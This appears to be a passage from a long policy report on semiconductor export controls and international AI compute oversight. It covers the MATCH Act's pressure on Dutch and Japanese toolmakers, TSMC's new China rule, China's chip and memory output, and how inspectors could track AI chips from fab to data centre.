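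Allies would have to adopt both kinds of control, or measures with the same practical effect. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their companies.

| Provision | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days after enactment |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
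| Servicing at covered Chinese fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, and a reporting clause implies a presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

In both texts, "servicing" includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on maintenance, so ASML could not get around the rule by having an engineer in Veldhoven talk a Chinese technician through a repair.

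The bill relies on the zero de minimis limit and on the test for a chip made with American technology. Commerce could also act indirectly under the bill, by letting Cymer export a laser to the Netherlands only on condition that ASML does not put it in a machine for China. The Dutch would find this harder to oppose on legal grounds, because every country may set conditions on its own exports.

An ally that aligned its export controls with America's could get the American controls lifted, but Commerce would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. Under the House text, lenient licensing counts as weakening. The Dutch could therefore copy the American list and still have the American controls restored if they approved too many license applications.

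### Allied objections and the defence bill

The Dutch government's main objection is to the bill's reach beyond American borders. In a written exchange in the Dutch parliament, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said that each country is responsible for its own export laws (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He called the Dutch approach surgical and warned that broad controls could damage the revenue and market position of chip equipment companies. The Dutch prime minister and two other ministers had raised the matter when they accompanied the king and queen to the United States. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven 2026) reports that in June Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress, and said "cooperation by force" would be undesirable. During the same visit he signed the Netherlands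 up to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains.

The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed unilaterally. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered EU complaints by calling the MATCH Act an initiative of Congress. Japan has as much reason to object, since Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon all sell to China, but its government seems to have said much less in public.

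Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. 葉 cites a JPMorgan forecast that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China now contributes about 20% of ASML's revenue, so JPMorgan presumably expects ASML to keep selling older machines there or to find other buyers.

In July the bill's supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching measures that might stall on their own can help them pass. Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) reported that three conservative groups then urged House leaders to keep the chip measures in. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for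 the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two days later, 葉 reported that the version tied to the defence bill gives allies 150 days.

The bill could still be delayed until 2027. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and needed changes that Congress might not finish in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support for further limits on chip technology for China. Sjoerdsma planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on 7 December that Republican senator Jim Banks was pressing for an immediate vote.

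### An American rule in TSMC's fabs

While Congress debated chipmaking equipment, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on what foreign factories may make with it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed which orders TSMC accepts from Chinese chip designers.

Previously, TSMC could check certain Chinese chip designs itself and, if their computing power and other characteristics fell below the American limits, make the chips without an individual licence. Under the new rule, the advanced chips of affected Chinese customers are treated as controlled by default, so TSMC needs a licence unless an exception applies. A US government list of approved designers includes NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

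The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) carries a Reuters account of TSMC's response, based on two people familiar with it. The company told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28 nm and 40 nm if they don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC must also check more closely where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and how the goods travel. These checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

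The rule probably closed a gap. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Most leading AI chips use 7 nm or finer processes, so the older processes still available to these designers are a poor substitute.

TSMC changed its practice within days, without Taiwan having to pass a law. The company had little choice because its fabs depend on American equipment and its largest AI customers are American. Taiwan would also do badly on Dylan's third condition, since it relies on the United States for arms.

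The customer checks may be more useful than the ban for tracking AI chips. They require a foundry to find out, before production starts, who is behind an order and where its chips will go. But TSMC collects this information to comply with American law, and only for customers who might have links to China.

### The case for and against binding allies

Supporters of the MATCH Act point first to servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk. Some experts think China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) also relies on expert assessments that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running. The paper comes from the Center for a New American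 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours the bill.

A service ban seems unlikely to halt Chinese fabs completely. ChinaTalk notes that many of the engineers who maintain ASML and Tokyo Electron machines are Chinese, and Chinese fabs could hire them if the two companies left. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion machine regularly needs new laser components from Cymer or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, and it is unclear from the bill whether these suppliers could keep delivering. RSLaser, a Chinese company, and dealers in copied parts might fill some of the gap. China's own etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced chips require, but it has no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines, so a service ban would do the most damage to lithography.

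The Netherlands could already do much of this damage by refusing licences for parts, so the bill would mainly change who decides to do it.

Supporters also argue that the present arrangement is unfair because American companies gave up Chinese business on the assumption that their foreign competitors would do the same, and those competitors have only partly done so. Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, says in the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that the arrangement "puts American companies last". Allies can reasonably reply that Washington wants Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up Chinese revenue while it lets American companies sell some AI chips to China. CNAS largely accepts this argument, so it wants the United States to tighten its own chip controls as well.

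A better argument for compelling allies is that no supplier country wants to be the first to leave the Chinese market. A common deadline would make them all act together, and each government could tell Beijing that it had no choice. The Dutch found that excuse useful in 2023. The argument would be less convincing if China punished the Netherlands anyway.

Opponents object that the bill would take a sovereign decision away from the governments concerned. The Dutch government could no longer judge export applications on their merits, even when it thought a sale harmless. Other countries can copy the method. In October 2025 China announced that foreign goods would need its permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, although it suspended the rule a month later.

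Forcing foreign toolmakers to comply also gives them a reason to remove American parts. If the rules apply only to tools with more than 25% American content, a company could escape them by replacing a few expensive components. If the threshold is zero, it would have to replace every part that counts as American, including chips designed with American software, and replacing only some would not help. A zero threshold therefore makes the rules much harder to escape in the short run, but it may also persuade some companies that only a fully independent supply chain is safe. Makers of simpler tools could build one long before ASML could.

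The classic precedent is the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. It had consulted its allies very little. European governments told their companies to carry on, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American firm, to deliver its compressors. The United States lifted the sanctions that November.

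ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would end the same way. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and both have tacitly accepted American action to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries. Western European leaders also thought the pipeline was vital to their energy supply, whereas sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. Relations have since survived worse disputes, including American threats to annex Greenland.

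In 1982 European manufacturers could finish the pipeline contracts because they already had the American parts or could do without them, but ASML needs American components for every EUV machine it builds. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, and the EU could extend it to cover the MATCH Act. But when the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they depended on access to the United States.

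## Whether export limits keep advanced chipmaking in a few places

The case for overseeing AI through its chips assumes that national export limits help keep advanced chipmaking concentrated. Concentration can mean few firms, few sites or few governments, and one of these can change without the others. TSMC's plants in Arizona add a site and place some of its advanced production under a second government, but they don't add a firm. If Intel stopped making its own advanced chips, one fewer firm would make them, but the United States would still host TSMC and Samsung.

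Inspectors would care most about the number of sites, because they have to visit each one. Treaty negotiators would care about the number of governments, since any of them can refuse to sign. The number of firms determines how many sets of production records exist and how many companies have experienced engineers a newcomer can hire.

### Plants in 2026 and plans for 2030

The table lists the main plants outside China, with the 2 nm class as a fixed threshold for logic. TSMC expects to make 1.4 nm chips in Taiwan before 2030, so some of the planned plants will be behind the leading edge by then. They will still be more advanced than the 3 nm lines that make NVIDIA's Rubin today.

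| Step | In production at the end of 2026 | Planned additions by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic at 2 nm class or finer | TSMC in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Samsung in Hwaseong, Intel in Arizona | TSMC in Taichung and Arizona, Samsung in Texas, Rapidus in Hokkaido |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in Japan and Taiwan | SK Hynix in Indiana, Micron in Idaho and Singapore |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | TSMC and SPIL in Taiwan, Amkor in South Korea on a small scale | TSMC and Amkor in Arizona |

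If all these plans succeed, the number of logic sites will double from four to eight, but the number of logic firms will rise only from three to four, with the addition of Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022. HBM and packaging will gain sites but no firms. Singapore will join Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States in hosting at least one step. More significantly, the United States will host all three steps, as only Taiwan and South Korea do now.

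Subsidies explain much of this spread. The United States awarded grants of US$6.6 billion to TSMC, about US$4.7 billion to Samsung and more than US$6 billion to Micron. In 2025 it converted its support for Intel into a stake of about 10%. Japan has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion, about US$11 billion, to Rapidus. Such plans are often delayed or dropped. Samsung originally planned to open its Texas fab in 2024, and Intel cancelled a German plant in 2025.

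National limits have done little to stop advanced chipmaking from spreading among allies. Taiwan's rule that plants abroad must lag behind those at home has not yet delayed a plant in Arizona, and South Korea can approve Samsung's newest process for Texas. The number of firms was also falling long before these rules mattered. More than 20 companies made leading-edge logic chips in the early 2000s, but only three went on to 7 nm. GlobalFoundries, an American company, could buy any machine it wanted and had begun installing EUV equipment in New York, but it gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost.

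Rapidus, which aims for volume production in 2027, will be a useful test of whether export rules are the main barrier to entry. It has EUV machines, a 2 nm process developed with IBM and a government willing to pay. If it still struggles with yield, know-how is probably a bigger barrier than any export rule, and repealing the Taiwanese and South Korean retention rules would do very little to change where advanced chips are made.

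Controls meant to deny China advanced chipmaking technology are a separate case, because China is the only country trying to build every step of the supply chain without the existing suppliers' consent.

### China's advanced wafers

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips, but estimates of the volume vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm in February, presumably per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called these figures conservative. Part of the gap may arise because installed capacity exceeds what the lines produce.

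A second Chinese firm, Hua Hong, can reportedly make 7 nm chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

SMIC's best process, N+3, is good engineering with old machines. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, which found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7 nm process, by exposing layers repeatedly with DUV light. TSMC began making N6 in 2020. Its N3P process, which NVIDIA uses for Rubin, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

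Yield is harder to establish. A simple model relates the share of working dies, Y, to the density of defects, D, and the area of the die, A:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies and 18% of 665 mm² dies would work. Those are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, and its predecessor, the 910C, respectively, so Huawei had a good reason to shrink them. The only attributed yield figure for SMIC is similar but weakly sourced. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a Korean press report, gives an expected 5 nm yield of around 30%.

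Even a 30% yield would probably be enough for Huawei. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², so it would provide 43 good dies, or 21 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. That would take about 50,000 wafers, or a little over 4,000 a month, which is well below even the lowest estimate of SMIC's advanced output.

Other Chinese designers are worse off. Liang and Li (2026) treat wafer supply as a more immediate constraint than design ability in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, though that figure includes its older processes.

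### Huawei's chips and their memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for NVIDIA. Most of Huawei's either use foreign HBM or do without HBM altogether:

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
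| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Epoch AI adjusts for performance by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. By this measure, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's equals 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA. The share is at most 6% within the estimate's range. The practical gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

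CFR, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, claims that Huawei would make less than half as much as NVIDIA even if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. That doesn't fit these numbers, because a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is 88 million, almost four times what NVIDIA will make in 2026. The claim could hold only for the small part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM.

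China's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most important figure to track. CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives NVIDIA an overall advantage of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2028.

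Huawei's output as a percentage of NVIDIA's is a good measure of who is ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues for judging the controls by the gap in AI computing power instead of by each new Chinese chip. But an agreement to limit dangerous AI training would have to account for absolute amounts. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. NVIDIA would be far ahead by then, but Huawei's 2030 output would be between half and four-fifths of NVIDIA's 2026 output.

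Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has by one estimate about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units on four buildings in satellite images to work out how much power the equipment inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were installed. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

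Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If one training run could use all of Horinger's chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, it would still pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about four days.

Horinger is also poor evidence that China can make advanced chips independently. About 105,000 of its roughly 113,000 working chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

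Huawei is not yet supplying the rest of the world either. In September it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded what it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). China's separate supply chain therefore adds one government to any future negotiation, but it has not so far given many other countries a second source of chips.

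### Chinese lithography machines

China has started making its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, according to a July report (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the rate at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

The most advanced of the Chinese machines also depends on a European part. SMIC and Huawei are testing a model from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng that uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Yuliangsheng is getting lenses from diverted or dismantled ASML machines, it will have trouble building many more machines of its own.

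Chinese EUV lithography is further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generates EUV light. James found that it had made no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that it was three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in volume, because a dim source makes each exposure slow.

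*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the publicity might be meant to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Forecasts that far ahead are little more than informed guesses, but an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors, stages and masks as well as a light source.

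### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls say that denying China tools has held back its chipmaking. Critics say the controls sped up China's switch to domestic tools by guaranteeing its toolmakers a market. ORF Middle East, a think tank, sees the EUV prototype as a sign that export controls can speed up self-reliance. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Both camps could be right, since the controls could leave China with fewer advanced chips but better domestic tools than it would otherwise have.

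China's plans from before 2019 count against the strongest version of the critics' case, because they show that China wanted to make its own chips before the controls. Beijing set up a research programme covering lithography in 2008 and a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it adopted a goal of meeting 70% of its chip needs at home by 2025. But Chinese fabs still preferred foreign machines while they could get them. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed its export. If SMIC had received that machine and others like it, it would hardly be using repeated DUV exposures today.

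The controls changed what Chinese fabs were willing to buy. A fab loses money while it tries out an unproven tool, so it needs a strong reason to start. According to the Financial Times, Huawei now invests in lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs such as SMIC's. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China was also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

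Stockpiling has made the effect of the controls harder to see. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, says Chinese firms had time to buy equipment because the Dutch and Japanese controls came 9 to 11 months after the American controls of October 2022. ASML's sales to China surged in 2023, which supports this claim. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before American limits took effect, and Huawei obtained roughly US$500 million of TSMC wafers by ordering through another company, Sophgo. Much of what looked like successful substitution in 2025 was therefore Huawei using up foreign parts.

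Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, so 2027 should be a fairer test of the memory controls. If Huawei's output falls towards what CXMT can support, the controls were working and the stockpile had hidden their effect. If output keeps growing without much smuggling, Chinese substitution is faster than Epoch AI's model allows.

Technical difficulty seems to affect Chinese suppliers' progress more than a guaranteed market does. They have done well in etching and deposition, which American controls restrict, but badly in lithography, where China has been unable to buy the best machines for longest. If a guaranteed market were the main cause of progress, they should have advanced most where the controls are tightest. Technical difficulty also seems to explain why South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much more easily than Japanese photoresist.

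China is also developing substitutes for tools it can still import. Huawei wants to make up for the low transistor density of SMIC's chips by stacking layers of logic, starting with phone chips and extending to its AI chips in 2030. Stacking requires hybrid bonding, which directly joins copper pads on two chips, and most hybrid bonding machines are not subject to export controls. China accounted for 27% of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Yet Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, launched its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Similarly, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the success of Chinese foundries in older chips largely to Chinese customers buying Chinese wafers, in a part of the market where the controls are comparatively light.

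SMIC's yields, the share of its chips that work, would be better evidence than any of the above. If SMIC could switch from foreign tools to Chinese ones without its yields falling, that would show the Chinese tools are real substitutes. No one outside the company seems to have reliable figures.

On present evidence, the controls have delayed China's advanced chipmaking by several years. They have probably also sped up the adoption of Chinese etching and deposition tools, though China would have wanted such tools anyway. So far, only the delay has visibly affected the number of AI chips.

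Export controls have mixed effects on international oversight. They leave China with fewer chips, but a growing share of those chips will come from suppliers that no outside government can stop. Without the controls, China would probably have more advanced fabs than it does now, but they would depend on ASML's parts and engineers, which foreign governments could threaten to cut off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, lists losing track of new chip production among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates it difficult to reverse. A regime that waited for secure metering inside chips would need advanced chipmaking to stay concentrated until about 2032 to 2034, beyond the period for which Epoch AI is confident that China will lag.

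### A disruption in Taiwan

Concentration is also risky, because one event in Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of advanced logic chips. Earthquakes are the most frequent danger and so far the most manageable. The large quake of 1999 cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu and halted them for days. One in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (about US$160 million), mostly in ruined wafers. TSMC has two main 2 nm sites, one in the north of the island and one in the south, so a single quake would probably not disable both for long.

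A blockade would be worse because Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Natural gas provides over 40% of its electricity, and Taiwan's gas stocks last less than two weeks. Deliveries of photoresist and spare parts would stop too. In a war the fabs might never restart, and building replacements elsewhere would take years, even if ASML sent every new machine to the new fabs.

Any monitoring system based on those fabs would fail along with the supply. Inspectors could no longer count chips as they left TSMC's plants, and might lose the records of earlier shipments. Supplier states could no longer reward or punish anyone by granting or withholding new chips. Chips already in data centres, including most of the roughly ten million that NVIDIA sold in 2025 and 2026, would keep running, and their owners would have a strong reason to hold on to them.

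If a war cut off supply from Taiwan, China's share of new AI chip production would rise sharply, since SMIC's fabs are on the mainland and NVIDIA's wafers come mostly from Taiwan. Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year is small compared with NVIDIA's 23 million, but it would be substantial compared with what Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American plants could make at short notice. Governments cut off from Taiwan would also rush to build their own fabs, and would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors during the war.

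The planned American plants offer some protection, but today they still rely too heavily on Taiwan's engineers and packaging for that to be enough. By 2030, with packaging in Arizona and memory from South Korea, Idaho and Indiana, the United States and its allies could keep making AI chips without Taiwan, though far fewer of them. Most of that protection comes from new sites owned by existing firms, so monitoring them would require more inspectors but few additional sets of company records. A Taiwanese lag rule strict enough to hold those plants back would limit the number of advanced sites and leave more of the supply exposed to a blockade.

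## What international oversight would need from chipmaking states

A national export licence records who is buying a machine or a chip and where the exporter says it will go. An international agreement to limit AI training would need to know where every powerful AI chip is and what its owner does with it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide that job into three tasks:

- Stop the owners of monitored chips from misusing them.
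- Bring every new chip under monitoring.
- Find the chips that owners have hidden.

International oversight would have to monitor new chips, find hidden ones and check for misuse. Only the monitoring of new chips depends mainly on the states that host chipmaking, because inspectors would have to follow each chip from inside the fab to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check for misuse at the data centres, where they could watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matches. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole building. Finding hidden chips is mostly intelligence work that relies on satellites, electricity and sales records, and whistleblowers.

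Keeping all new chips under oversight would also make the search for hidden chips much smaller, because inspectors would need to look for them only once, when the agreement starts.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. Fewer include the measures that would require the most from chipmaking states. Three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

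### From the fab to the data centre

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with detailed rules for monitoring chip production. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new AI chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly to their installation in a declared facility. The draft leaves the inspection methods to an annex that has not been written.

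Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many of these measures. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assumed political will as strong as America's after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and had low confidence in most of the ratings. The ratings are therefore little help in predicting whether Taiwan or South Korea would agree to inspections. Their work and the draft treaty both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Koopmanschap and Barten borrow much of their model from the treaty, so the technical case rests largely on one group's thinking.

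Monitoring would begin with chipmaking states declaring every plant that can make AI chips and the important machines inside it. The list would be short for now, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the newest AI chips. They rate tracking components and raw materials as medium, with one to three years of preparation, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

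The draft treaty is much stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but every transfer of equipment would need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. ASML would need China's consent to send an EUV machine to TSMC or Intel, and the United States' consent to send one to SMIC. Scher and colleagues argue for the stricter rule because a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few, and a state might join the agreement, build up its fabs and then leave.

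Inspectors would next count what the plants produce. Scher and Thiergart rate the continuous monitoring of fabs as high and achievable within a year, using inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. But a count of wafers is not a count of chips, because some of the dies on each wafer don't work. An example in round numbers shows the problem:

- A fab processes 4,000 wafers a month for a processor that, like Rubin, needs two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.
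- Each wafer holds 60 dies, of which 60% work. That gives 144,000 good dies, enough for 72,000 processors, or about as many Rubins as NVIDIA ships in a month.
- The fab reports a yield of 55% and diverts the difference, which is 12,000 good dies, or 6,000 processors.

Counting wafers would not reveal that working processors had been passed off as scrap. NVIDIA's 2026 chips average about four times the speed of an H100, so the missing processors would equal roughly 24,000 H100s every month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the scrapped dies and watch them being destroyed.

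They would also have to count memory. The 6,000 missing processors need 48,000 HBM stacks, which come from another company and usually another country. Anyone hiding the processors would have to falsify the records of both the fab and the memory maker, which is much harder than falsifying either alone.

At the packaging plant, inspectors can compare the number of dies and HBM stacks that go in with the number of accelerators that come out. AI chips are also easiest to recognise there. Scher and colleagues would identify them mainly by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, and the HBM is attached only during packaging. A test based on HBM alone would miss accelerators that use slower memory, as about half of Huawei's do.

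Each finished accelerator then needs an identity that its owner cannot copy onto another chip. Ordinary serial numbers are too easy to fake. Scher and Thiergart expect secure identities, such as those based on a secret key inside the chip, to take one to three years.

A custody record would track each AI chip from the packaging plant onward. Under the draft treaty, a member state would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moved AI chips. It would also update its chip register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not report a working chip as burnt out and then sell it. Scher and Thiergart give a high rating to both a registry of owners and locations and the counting of chips in data centres, and judge both achievable within a year.

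If inspectors could not track a plant's output, Article VI would require the plant to stop making AI chips until they could. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback that makes the scheme workable, because there are so few plants to stop. The executive council could also cap total annual production to prevent stockpiling. Closing an entire logic fab would be very costly, since most advanced wafers go into phones, computers and other products. Stopping the HBM lines or the packaging of accelerators would do far less damage to other industries.

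National rules already provide some of what each step needs:

| Step | What national rules supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring machines and fabs | The end user and destination of controlled Dutch machines that leave the EU, and of Japanese tools bound for China | Machines sold before the controls, later moves and resales, equipment on no list |
| Counting wafers, dies and HBM stacks | The customers behind some orders at TSMC, and South Korean reviews of exports of HBM know-how | Any count of output |
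| Inspecting packaging | American licences for HBM going to China | Stacks that go to Taiwan or stay in South Korea, and chips ruined in packaging |
| Recording custody | The buyer, destination and stated use of licensed exports | Domestic sales, resale and actual use |
| Halting fabs | The power to refuse machines, parts and materials, and brief emergency powers over South Korean HBM | A lasting legal power to stop production under a treaty |

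The largest gap is in custody records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan's planned licences for AI chips cover only sales to China, and a sale from NVIDIA to Microsoft inside the United States needs no export licence, so licensing officials know least about the places where most of the chips are.

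Company accounts fill only part of this gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that passes the chips on.

### How much one missing percent would matter

Koopmanschap and Barten write that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, a figure they take from Epoch AI. The figure almost certainly measures computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI says Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. China's share also supports this reading, since Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the 20.2 million to China, or 5.5%, and Epoch AI puts China's share of computing power at just over 5%.

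Epoch AI counts a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s and any chip slower than an H100 as less than one, so the number of physical chips could be higher or lower than 20.2 million.

If 1% of this computing power went untracked, 202,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't specify which kind. If they are H100s, the missing 1% could support two 100,000-GPU runs at once, or 20 runs of 10,000. If they are as fast as a TPUv7, the larger run needs 230,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the missing amount, which could still support eight of the smaller runs. The 100,000 figure is probably more realistic for the newest models, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines already contained more than 100,000 chips.

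The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much lower than the compute used in a frontier training run. A cluster of 202,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would pass it in three and a half hours. A hidden cluster of 10,000, or 0.05% of the total, would need about three days.

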